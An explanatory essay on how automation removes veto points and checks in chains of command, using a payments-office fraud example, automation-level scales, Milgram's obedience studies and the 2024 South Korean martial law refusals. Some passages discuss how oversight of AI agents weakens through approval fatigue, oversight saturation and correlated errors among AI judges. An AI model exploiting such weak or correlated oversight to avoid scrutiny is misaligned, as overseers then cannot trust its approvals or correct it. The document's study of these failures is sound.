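# How Automation Removes Intermediate Veto Points in Chains of Command

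## What is a veto point, and how can automation remove one?

A veto point is a place in a chain of command where someone can stop or delay an order before it takes effect. The chain is the path an order takes from whoever gives it to whoever carries it out, such as from a general to a gun crew or from a bank's director to a payments clerk. For most of history every link was a person, because someone had to carry the message, copy it, interpret it and act on it. Any of those people could ask a question, lose the paper or refuse. Computers and fast communications have since taken over many of the links, often removing the chance to refuse.

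The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, describes automation as a device or system taking over a function that a human used to perform and performing it on its own. This suggests how automation can remove a veto point. The machine takes over the function, but it can't do the other things the person could do while performing it, such as refuse, unless someone thinks to build them in.

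### From parliaments to chains of command

The term "veto point" comes from political science. Ellen Immergut compared Switzerland, France and Sweden in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990) to find out why doctors had blocked national health insurance in some countries but not in others. Swedish doctors lost the most, even though they appeared strong because they were scarce (89 per 100,000 people in 1958, against 107 in France and 141 in Switzerland) and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association. In 1969 the Swedish government put all hospital doctors on salary and ended their right to practise privately, while Swiss politicians, after many attempts, had still not enacted national health insurance by 1970.

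Immergut argued that a political decision needs agreement "at several points along a chain of decisions", and that the three countries' chains could be blocked at different points. The Swedish cabinet had a disciplined majority in both houses of parliament, so nobody further along could overturn its decisions. French cabinets of the Fourth Republic had no stable majority, so parliament could overturn theirs. In Switzerland, voters could still reject a law in a referendum after both cabinet and parliament had approved it. A group's power to block a law therefore depended on whether it could reach one of these points in the system.

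George Tsebelis shifted attention from the veto point to whoever occupies it. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree to any change in the status quo. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* adds that such players may get their power from a constitution or acquire it through politics, as a party does when it joins a governing coalition. Having this power does not guarantee being able to use it. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), which compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, argues that an opposition's ability to block a government through veto points depends on how stable the party system is.

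The idea of a veto point needs some adjustment before it fits an army or a bank. A parliament is doing its job when it votes down a bill, but people in the middle of a chain of command usually have a duty to pass orders on. Their vetoes tend to be smaller and less respectable, such as querying an order, asking for it in writing, or delaying it until Monday. The definition should include delay because many orders are only worth giving for a few hours.

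### Designed and incidental vetoes

Suppose a treasurer orders payments for an office. A supervisor receives the orders and must sign anything above £100,000. A checker compares each order with the contract and the invoice, and signs too. A clerk then types the payment into the bank's terminal. At noon one Friday, the treasurer orders a £480,000 payment to a builder, at a new account number, by four o'clock. The order is a mistake because a fraudster has written to the treasurer in the builder's name.

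The supervisor and the checker are intermediaries, who receive an order and pass it on. The clerk is the executor, who carries it out. The two signatures are designed vetoes, which are checks written into the rules. Together they make up a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together. Armies also have a designed veto called the staff check, in which specialists such as lawyers or intelligence officers review a proposed order before the commander approves it.

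The clerk has no signing authority and no right to refuse anything, but has typed this builder's old account number every month for six years, so may notice the change and call to check. This gives the clerk an incidental veto, the kind people have when they can stop an order only because the work needs their labor or cooperation. Intermediaries have incidental vetoes as well as designed ones, since a supervisor who dislikes an order can always delay it.

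A case from 1926 shows how far the effects of an incidental veto can reach. In May, on the eve of Britain's general strike, the *Daily Mail* had prepared a leading article calling on law-abiding citizens to put themselves at the service of king and country. According to a London cable in *Case of "Daily Mail"*, held in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, a printers' union demanded changes and the editor refused. The compositors, process workers and telegraphists decided that the paper's policy was none of their business and resolved to keep working. But the printers, machine managers, stereotypers and packers stopped work, so the paper did not appear. The National Archives' *The general strike* recounts that the Cabinet heard the news on the evening of 2 May, and that the government announced that its talks with the unions had broken down.

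Packers had a say over editorials because of the production timetable, although no rule gave them one. CPBML, a British communist party whose account favours the print unions, traces the unions' strength to the production process. It says newspapers had to reach readers before work, a delay of a few hours could prevent that, and employers put up with the unions' power "because they had to".

Such vetoes are not always safeguards. The printers of 1926 stopped a newspaper from publishing an opinion. During the miners' strike of 1984–85, the *Sun* planned to show the miners' leader Arthur Scargill in what looked like a Nazi salute, but the paper came out without the picture. The Socialist Party's *1986 Wapping strike*, also written from the unions' side, describes this favorably as "a form of workers' oversight". Many readers will approve of one of these refusals and not the other. Rupert Murdoch,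 who owned the *Sun*, approved of neither sort of power, and in January 1986 he announced massive job cuts, with no place for the unions at the company's Wapping plant. An owner can therefore deliberately remove an incidental veto if the people who hold it use it conspicuously enough.

### Formal and real authority

The right to stop an order is of little use to someone who cannot tell which orders to stop. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of the difference between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the model, real authority goes to whoever has the information.

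A boss and a subordinate have to choose one project, or none, from a set of options that look alike at the start. At least one option is bad enough that nobody would want to pick blind. The boss learns what the options are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*; each can raise the probability by spending effort. A boss who knows the answer picks her own favourite, which brings her a profit of *B*. If she does not know and the subordinate does, he proposes *his* favourite, which brings her only α*B* on average, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far their interests agree. She accepts it, because refusing gets her nothing and guessing could be worse. Her expected payoff is

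*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The middle term is the rubber stamp.

In the payments office, the supervisor signs what the checker has looked into, so the supervisor is the boss in the model and the checker is the subordinate. Suppose *e* is 0.9 and α is 0.5. If the supervisor studies the orders well enough for *E* to be 0.6, the checker in effect decides 36% of the time, and the supervisor gets 0.78 of *B* before the cost of effort. If a heavier workload lowers *E* to 0.05, the checker decides about 86% of the time and the supervisor's share falls to 0.48, though the supervisor still has the same right to refuse.

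Aghion and Tirole count overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. They see some benefit in this, because a subordinate who expects to get his way works harder at finding things out. Their result does not carry over directly to checks, though. They assume that the subordinate's preferred proposal is always worth something to the boss, so it is sensible to approve it without checking. A checker exists for the cases where that assumption fails. When the proposal is a fraud, approving it without checking is about the worst thing a checker can do. An approval step that still exists on paper but no longer stops anything is a nominal check.

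### Where approval becomes objection

Engineers have a scale for how much of a decision a machine has taken over. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles. The abstract of *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) covers manipulators, sensors and control languages, but does not mention offices or armies. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but it was never meant to.

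The scale has ten levels. Sorting them by what happens when the human does nothing splits them in two.

| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human does everything | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
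| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | The action has happened, and the human may not know |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for that | The action has happened, and the human may not know |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the human | The action has happened, and the human may not know |

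The default reverses between level 5, where nothing happens until someone approves, and level 6, where the action goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Anyone who is ill, at lunch, behind with the post or merely uneasy now counts as a yes instead of a no, though the change can look like a small courtesy to busy people. An uneasy supervisor can stop an order at level 5 by leaving it unsigned, but at level 6 has to object by name before the deadline.

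A decent counterargument is that constant requests for approval wear people out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two AI companies, Perplexity and Anthropic, both name "approval fatigue", in which users get into the habit of clicking yes, as a core vulnerability of AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited supervision). It also cites Anthropic's measurements of its own users, in which experienced users approved automatically more often but also interrupted more often. An attentive objector may well be more useful than an inattentive approver. Whether that is enough to justify level 6 depends on whether the objector has enough time and some way to see that a particular order is unusual.

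Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the scale itself. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he calls it "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, so any increase in automation counts as a loss of human control. He would put the two on separate axes and aim for high levels of both. If he is right, an office can automate without losing any vetoes. But someone has to design for that outcome, and vetoes mostly disappear in offices where no one has.

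### Seven routes

Go back to that Friday, the £480,000 and the wrong account number. Automation can take the vetoes out of the office in seven ways.

*The role disappears with its task.* The office buys software that sends signed orders to the bank as a file, so nobody needs to type them any more. The clerk leaves, and nobody telephones the builder, since the call was never part of the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the attitude behind such purchases, in which the designer regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so tries to get rid of him. She also mentioned an automated plant where managers had to be present through the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Unlike the clerk, those operators still had their jobs and a switch.

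*The top gains a direct line to the bottom.* In this case, everyone keeps their post, but the treasurer gets a screen for sending orders straight to the clerk, at first only urgent ones. The supervisor and the checker can still refuse any order that reaches them, but fewer and fewer do. Military planners apply the same idea on a larger scale in network-centric warfare, which tries to increase fighting power by linking everyone on the battlefield. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, writing at MIT, listed information overload among the ten difficulties they foresaw for the humans supervising such a network. A treasurer with a direct line to every clerk also has more to read, and the supervisor and the checker no longer do part of that reading.

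*Automation can reverse the default.* The supervisor's screen now shows a notice that the payment will go out at four o'clock unless someone objects. This is the move from level 5 to level 6. If the supervisor is away until half past four and no one else objects, the payment goes out without anyone's approval.

*The checker is overloaded.* When people processed payments by hand, forty a day reached the checker, who had twelve minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The software makes it easy to send small payments one at a time, so four thousand now arrive each day, leaving about seven seconds for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" in the case of AI agents, which can produce output faster than people can review it. Slowing the flow would help only up to a point, because people also lose attention when the work is dull. Bainbridge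 cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Requiring the checker to write a log does not solve this, since people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

A checker with plenty of time may still go wrong if the software marks each order with a green tick. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two errors. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a checker passes the builder's payment because no warning appeared. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when the checker passes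 the payment because the tick was green.

The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the product and planted 12 wrong suggestions among the last 40 cases, so the figures do not carry over directly to a working clinic, let alone to a payments office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected a wrong AI suggestion less often when the correction took extra work. In most approval systems, refusing takes more work than approving because a refusal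 needs a reason.

*Two approvals merge under one credential.* The new system requires a login instead of a signature. The supervisor gives the checker a password before going on leave, or the IT department merges their accounts into a single "approver" with both powers. One person can now approve the payment twice, and the bank still receives the two separately time-stamped approvals that the two-person rule requires.

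*All checkers rely on one source.* Suppose that the supervisor and the checker are separate, attentive people with separate logins. Both look up the builder's account number in the supplier file, which someone has already updated because of the fraudster's letter, so both find that the order matches and approve it. In the paper office, the checker had the original contract in a cabinet and the clerk remembered the old number. Now the two are correlated checkers, who tend to make the same mistakes because they share data, training or a model. How much the second one adds depends on how often they fail together. This change does not affect the rating on the ten-level scale, since both approvals are still at level 5. It does show up in a later refinement by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which separates four stages of a task (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting). In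 this office, automation has touched only the first.

*The decision moves into code.* The software comes with a rule that any payment below £500,000 to a supplier on the approved list goes out at once. A programmer at the vendor chose that figure, perhaps years ago, for a different customer. Slides from a workshop on satellite ground systems, GSAW (2013), cite the psychologist James Reason's 1990 observation that automation merely moves human error from the operator to the designer, the maintenance staff and the supervisor. Judgement also moves from the operator to these people. The programmer could have exercised a kind of veto by declining to write the rule, but only by refusing a whole class of payments before any of them existed. Nobody at the vendor sees Friday's order. The supervisor cannot fill the gap by watching the program work because, as Bainbridge points out, a human cannot check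 fast automatic decisions in real time, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

Real systems combine these routes. The software that makes the clerk redundant also greatly increases the number of payments, and that increase then becomes the reason for reversing the default.

### Why the loss goes unnoticed

Before an office automates, somebody writes a specification, a list of what the new system must do, usually by asking each person what their job consists of. The clerk answers that the job is keying in payments. The clerk also rings the builder when a number looks odd, but this happens perhaps twice a year and the clerk may not think to mention it. The specification therefore includes the signatures, at least as boxes to tick, but omits the telephone call. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review, use the term "automation abuse" for designers and managers automating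 functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. An incidental veto like the clerk's call was already a by-product of the old arrangement, because nobody had designed it.

The archives don't help much either. A clerk who quietly drops an order takes care to leave no trace, and there is nothing to record if the treasurer never sends a doubtful order because the clerk would ask about it. Immergut similarly noticed that medical associations with real political influence did not need to strike, so a historian who measured their power by counting strikes would have missed it. A manager deciding whether to keep a check faces the same difficulty. If the check has stopped nothing in ten years, it may be useless, or it may be so well known that nobody tries anything. The refusals that did leave a record, such as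 the blank space in the *Sun*, were conspicuous and are probably a poor sample of the rest.

When a designed veto has become nominal, the paperwork improves, because four thousand approvals a day each leave a record with a time and a name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that oversight saturation can be under way long before any particular failure gets through. Luck can also hide it, because most payments are honest and a checker who approves them all without reading will be right about nearly all of them.

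The checker's skill can hide the loss of a veto point for a while longer. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the early 1980s were "riding on" the skills of monitors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about people who supervise AI agents: "Oversight degrades the overseer." In the payments office, the first person to use the new screen is the old checker, who still knows roughly what a builder's invoice should look like and still catches the occasional bad one. The replacement, hired six years later, has only ever used the screen and lacks that experience.

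## Do people in the middle of a chain of command refuse bad orders?

The supervisor, the checker and the clerk protect the payments office only if they would sometimes refuse a bad order. If people in such posts pass on nearly anything, they are a weak check, and replacing them with software loses little. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962, run mostly at Yale University. The results are discouraging overall, but much less so in some conditions than in others.

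### Milgram's variations

In Milgram's obedience experiments, each participant played a "teacher" who was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. An experimenter stood by and told the teacher to go on. In one of the 23 versions, nearly two-thirds of participants reached 450 volts, and this is the figure textbooks usually report. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% reached 450 volts, though the rate varied greatly with the set-up.

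| Set-up | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two other teachers press the participant to go on | 29 of 40 |
| The participant reads out the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves, and the participant has a phone number for him | 9 of 40 |
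| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The participants who only read out the questions were the most obedient of all. Part of the reason may be that they sat beside someone who gave the shocks without complaint. But only 29 of 40 went to the end when two colleagues urged participants on, so their companion's influence probably doesn't explain all of it. Haslam and colleagues ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature of the set-up changes the odds of full obedience when the other features stay the same. They estimated that having an indirect role multiplied the odds by about nine (a coefficient of 2.22). That estimate rests on one group of 40 people, though, and its standard error allows for anything from about 2.5 times to 34.

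In 1974, Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann ran an experiment that resembled a chain of command more closely than one in which participants read out questions. They had some participants pass on the order to give a shock and others carry it out. Those who passed on the order obeyed to the end more often than those who carried it out.

Intermediaries may resist bad orders less than executors do, so a long chain of command is not necessarily a safe one. If the pattern in Milgram's experiments holds in a payments office, automation starts by removing the clerk, the person most likely to refuse. It may not hold, because Milgram's executors could hear someone screaming and a payments clerk would not.

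When two colleagues refused, full obedience fell from 25 in 40 to 4 in 40, so refusal spreads when people can see it. A supervisor who rejects an order across a shared desk may embolden the checker, but probably won't if the rejection happens on a private screen. Distance from authority also reduced obedience, to 9 in 40 when the experimenter left the room and 15 in 40 when he left recorded instructions behind. Fast communications tend to counteract this distance, because a commander with a live link to the scene is in effect still present.

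Psychologists still argue about what Milgram measured. Many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and someone who thinks the shocks are fake isn't obeying an order to hurt anybody. Haslam and colleagues also point to tape recordings in which the experimenter goes well beyond his four scripted prompts. Comparing versions of the experiment is more reliable than relying on the headline obedience rate, but it is still imperfect, because Milgram's own notes suggest that participants found some versions harder to take seriously than others. Researchers have since adapted the experiment to language models, which raises different doubts about whether the subject believes the scenario.

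### Seoul, 3 December 2024

A recent case in South Korea involved real orders and left an unusually full court record. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. He sent troops to the National Assembly, where the opposition held a majority and could vote to demand that he lift martial law.

South Korean law puts a check at the top of the chain of command by requiring the State Council, the country's cabinet, to deliberate before a president declares martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* shows the court found that he had briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine ministers but had given them no chance to express opinions. He went ahead without their signatures on the declaration. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison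 sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon then falsified the official proclamation to cover up the lapse, so for a while the document made it look as if the check had been followed. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for this and for later resisting arrest.

The checks that worked were further down the chain of command, and most of them worked by causing delay. Yoomin Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, collected examples in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025). Special forces helicopters needed approval from Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command to enter Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, including once at 22:46, because the special forces would not clearly state the purpose of the flight. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's automation scale,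 they could have taken off while he was still asking questions.

Military staff lawyers acted as a check on orders. When the Defense Counterintelligence Command was ordered to seize the National Election Commission's servers, the command's legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six of her colleagues objected. At the Army's 1st Corps, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal. That corps sent no troops, according to Won, though other corps did.

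Some ordinary soldiers also stalled. According to a lawmaker cited in The Korea Times (2024), troops sent to the election commission put off their orders by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. No servers left the building, but the Constitutional Court found that troops there had confiscated the phones of staff on duty and photographed the computer system, so the operation partly succeeded.

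At the Assembly, Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki of the special forces had orders to drag lawmakers out and, in Won's words, "responded passively". Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command had similar orders but told follow-up troops to wait at Seogang Bridge, short of the island where the Assembly stands. At 01:02 the lawmakers voted to demand an end to martial law, and the soldiers soon withdrew.

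In *Who do the soldiers stand for?*, the commentator Wang (2025) thinks the vote would have failed without the delays. The timing suggests that the helicopter delay could not have been enough by itself. The special forces arrived 82 minutes before the vote, and without Colonel Kim's refusals they would have had about two hours. Eighty-two minutes is plenty of time for determined soldiers to clear a chamber if nobody is in the way. The Constitutional Court credited both citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, but did not try to determine how much each contributed.

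### Who counts as a refuser?

Wang noticed that lieutenant colonels and colonels stalled, while the generals above them tried to carry out most of what Yoon wanted. In September 2026 a Seoul court convicted five of the commanders and sentenced them to between nine and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). One of them was Lee Jin-woo, who headed the Capital Defense Command. According to 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*, the court took into account that Lee had told his men to go unarmed and that they had not used direct force. But the judges attributed the lack of force to passive field officers and soldiers and to resisting citizens, and said it did not clear Lee.

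This looks like Kilham and Mann's result on a national scale, with people at the top willing to pass on orders and people nearer the lawmakers reluctant. I would not rely on it heavily.

Wang has other explanations: the defence minister had promoted fellow graduates of the military academy to the key commands, and the generals were about ten years older than the field officers. The colonels were also intermediaries, with soldiers below them.

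Courts have since convicted some of the people credited with resisting orders that night. In December 2024, SOFX's *South Korean Special Forces Commander Refused Orders from President* described Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun as having refused orders. A court later sentenced him to nine years, finding that he had played the leading part in sending special forces into the Assembly, though it reduced his sentence because he had cooperated with investigators. Won's list of people who objected includes the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, who did not carry out the order to arrest lawmakers but did send police to the Assembly. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, he received 12 years in February 2026, in the same judgment that gave Yoon a life sentence. Yoon has appealed, and the ruling is due in January 2027.

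Colonel Cho's case is the hardest to classify. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025 for refusing illegal orders, but in August 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in the insurrection. The prosecutor alleges that he first sent counter-terrorism troops into the Assembly grounds and passed down the order to remove lawmakers, and that he was still ordering troops in after the vote (최, 2026, *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*). *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief* (Yu, 2026) dates his instruction to wait at the bridge to around 1 a.m., within minutes of the vote. An earlier special prosecutor had taken a different view of him. His trial opened on 12 November 2026, and the judges began by criticising how the prosecution had presented its evidence (박, 2026, *'서강대교 회군' 조성현 첫 재판…法, 종합특검에 "부동의 진술조서 현출 안 돼" 지적*).

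Whatever the court decides, an officer can relay an order at eleven o'clock and delay it at one. According to Yu, the prosecutors argue that relaying the first order was enough for the offence. That gives the next colonel a good reason to refuse an order immediately, but less reason to change his mind once he has passed it on.

This much detail is available only because the attempt failed and the courts then questioned everyone involved. Famous refusals, including those of officers who doubted false missile warnings, are a selected sample of cases where someone refused, turned out to be right and survived to be asked about it. They show that people in the middle can refuse, but not how often they do. Estimating that would also require counting the corps that did send troops, which far fewer people have written about.

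### What makes refusal easier

Oberfield (2026), in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, avoided the selection problem by running a survey experiment with American servicemembers. Faced with anti-democratic leadership from a president, some remained committed to following orders and others were open to disobeying. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made respondents more willing to disobey unlawful orders. The same kind of message from military leaders had no effect, which is surprising in an institution built on rank. People may well be braver in a survey than in front of a commanding officer. Still, the result fits the version of Milgram's experiment in which two experimenters disagreed and only 4 of 20 participants went to the end. It also fits events in Seoul, where soldiers left soon after the Assembly voted, although by then they had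 a legal reason to leave as well as a political signal.

Laws can make it less risky to refuse a bad order. American civil servants have had explicit protection since 2017, when Congress unanimously passed the Follow the Rules Act. Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, explain that agencies may not fire, demote or otherwise punish a federal employee for refusing an order that would violate the Constitution, a statute or a regulation. The protection does not cover refusals based only on disagreement with a policy. Bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board have the final say on whether an order was unlawful, so employees have to decide whether to refuse before they know if the law protects them.

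Gotbaum and O'Keefe believe that most federal employees have never heard of the Act, though they cite no survey. They describe Social Security staff who, fearing for their jobs, kept giving access to records after a court prohibited it, and an FBI supervisor who resigned when told to drop an investigation. A person who resigns avoids carrying out the order but leaves it in place for a successor. Gotbaum and O'Keefe add that the administration has undermined the agencies that hear complaints. If so, telling employees about their rights would solve only part of the problem.

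South Korean law still tells soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, reports that the defence ministry is considering a procedure in which soldiers would first object to an order, so that its legality could be assessed, and could then refuse it in certain cases. Opposition lawmakers worry that soldiers would abuse a right to refuse and disrupt the chain of command.

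They have a point, because people who can delay unlawful orders can delay lawful ones just as well. Weeks after his impeachment, Yoon used presidential security forces to resist investigators who had come to arrest him. The guards were obeying their own superior, but they were also able to stop the investigators from carrying out a legal order. Having soldiers object before they refuse would filter out some bad refusals. It would also take time, so its effect would depend largely on whether the order could be carried out before the objection was answered. Colonel Kim's questions delayed the helicopters only because they needed his approval to enter Seoul's airspace.

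## How much does a second or third checker add?

If a checker stops only four bad orders in ten, an office could hire three more like him and expect far fewer bad orders to get through. Many organisations reason this way when they add a signature to a form after something has gone wrong. The value of the extra signature depends on whether the new checker catches bad orders the others miss, and on how many good orders he holds up.

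### The arithmetic of a chain

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) worked out how people's mistakes in rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones add up in different organisations. In what they call a hierarchy, a project moves up a level only if the level below approves it, so every level has a veto by design.

Suppose each checker passes a good order with probability *g* and a bad one with probability *b*, and the checkers err independently. A chain of *n* checkers then passes *g*ⁿ of the good orders and *b*ⁿ of the bad ones. The table uses invented but plausible values of 0.98 for *g* and 0.6 for *b*, and assumes that 1 order in 100 is bad.

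| Checkers | Good orders passed | Bad orders passed | The last checker pays if one passed bad order costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 60% | 5 blocked good orders |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 8 blocked good orders |
| 3 | 94% | 22% | 13 blocked good orders |
| 4 | 92% | 13% | 22 blocked good orders |

Each new checker blocks nearly as many good orders as the one before, but has fewer bad ones left to catch. For every 10,000 orders, an office that goes from two checkers to four stops about 23 more bad ones and blocks about 377 more good ones. Even ignoring their salaries, the two extra checkers are therefore worth adding only if passing a bad order does more than about 16 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

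In the payments office, blocking a good payment might delay it by a morning and annoy a builder, while passing a fraudulent one loses £480,000, so four checkers seem worthwhile. For an artillery battery whose targets move every ten minutes, two may be too many. Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), extends the model to any number of levels and notes that when incoming projects are good enough, any scrutiny makes an organisation worse off. On the figures above, even the first checker is a mistake if passing a bad order does less harm than blocking five good ones.

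They also count the work of checking. A hierarchy reduces this work because the second checker reads only the orders the first has passed. But when nearly all orders are good, the reduction is small, and the second checker still has to read 9,762 out of 10,000 orders.

The effect of adding a checker depends heavily on how an office combines the verdicts. Sah and Stiglitz contrast the hierarchy with a "polyarchy", in which a project goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it. Two checkers arranged like this pass 84% of bad orders, more than one checker would alone. An office can create this arrangement without noticing, for instance by letting staff send a payment to whichever of two managers is free, because anyone the first manager refuses can then try the second.

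A committee that tolerates some dissent can make fewer errors of both kinds than a chain. If ten checkers read every order and nine must approve it, 98% of good orders pass and only 5% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz remark that if checking cost nothing, an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions. Software makes some kinds of checking very cheap, so large committees of automated checkers are an obvious option. But no single member of such a committee can stop an order, so a clerk who knows that the account number is wrong can be outvoted by nine colleagues who don't.

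The model's checkers reduce everything they learn to a yes or a no, but a real checker, like that clerk, can phone the builder and tell the supervisor what the builder said. Checkers in the model are also just as careful whether or not others are checking too, and this is the assumption that fails most often in practice.

### Checkers who make the same mistake

Three people at Citibank approved the same mistaken payment in 2020. This need not mean that their errors were linked, because three independent checkers who each pass 60% of bad orders would all pass the same one about one time in five. But people in one office usually share a screen, a supplier file and a training course, so a bad order that gets past one of them will often get past the rest.

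A simple way to model this is to assume that the checkers share a single verdict on half of all orders, perhaps because the verdict depends only on the supplier file, and judge the other half independently. The chain then passes 0.5*b* + 0.5*b*ⁿ of bad orders. Four such checkers pass about 36%, the same as two independent ones, and they block slightly more good orders. However many checkers there are, at least 30% of bad orders get through, because extra checkers make no difference on the half of orders where they all share a verdict.

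Researchers have measured this problem most carefully in AI models that grade or check other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten AI judges, where 0 means no link and 1 means identical errors. They estimate that, with this correlation, the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for correlated samples, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation, gives the same answer. It also implies that no number of judges with that correlation could provide more information than about 4.8 independent ones.

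The chain of checkers gives a similar result. If the checkers share a verdict on 21% of orders instead of half, ten of them pass 13% of bad orders, the same share as four independent checkers. But an average can hide how mistakes are spread among the checkers. Hossain and colleagues found that mistakes common to nearly all the judges did different damage from mistakes concentrated in a small group, and required a different voting rule.

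Buying better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. An office that picks the two strongest models gets a lower *b* from each but loses some of the independence that made the second worth buying.

Mixing different types of checker may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It could not determine why, but possible causes include shared training, unstated conventions in the marking scheme, and disagreement among the human raters whose marks served as the right answers. If human disagreement explains much of the correlation, some of these "shared errors" are reasonable judgments on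 cases where the raters were split.

Four copies of one model that always agree pass 60% of bad orders, the same as one copy would, but leave four approvals in the log. Researchers have measured how often single AI agents go along with bad orders, but this gives *b* for one agent, not the share of bad orders that a chain of agents would pass.

The log doesn't show when checkers have made the same mistake. Offices tend to look again at an order when the checkers disagree, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two AI overseers looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong. The paper tried to get around this by showing each model a claim and its logical opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the test can detect an error without anyone knowing which claim is true. It can't detect the error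 if a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so it would still miss some shared mistakes.

### Two people in the laboratory

Unlike copies of a model, people may relax when somebody else is also watching. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person catches the errors that automation induces in the first. They put 144 students through simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs.

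In the experiment described in Skitka's report to NASA, the pilot used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a row of gauges and pressed a button at certain points on a map. An automated aid announced when something needed doing, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. All participants knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

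If one person misses about 31% of the unannounced events, two people working independently should both miss under 10%, or about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each size, a fall from 1.85 to 0.6 should have been easy to detect, so something made both members of a pair tend to miss the same events.

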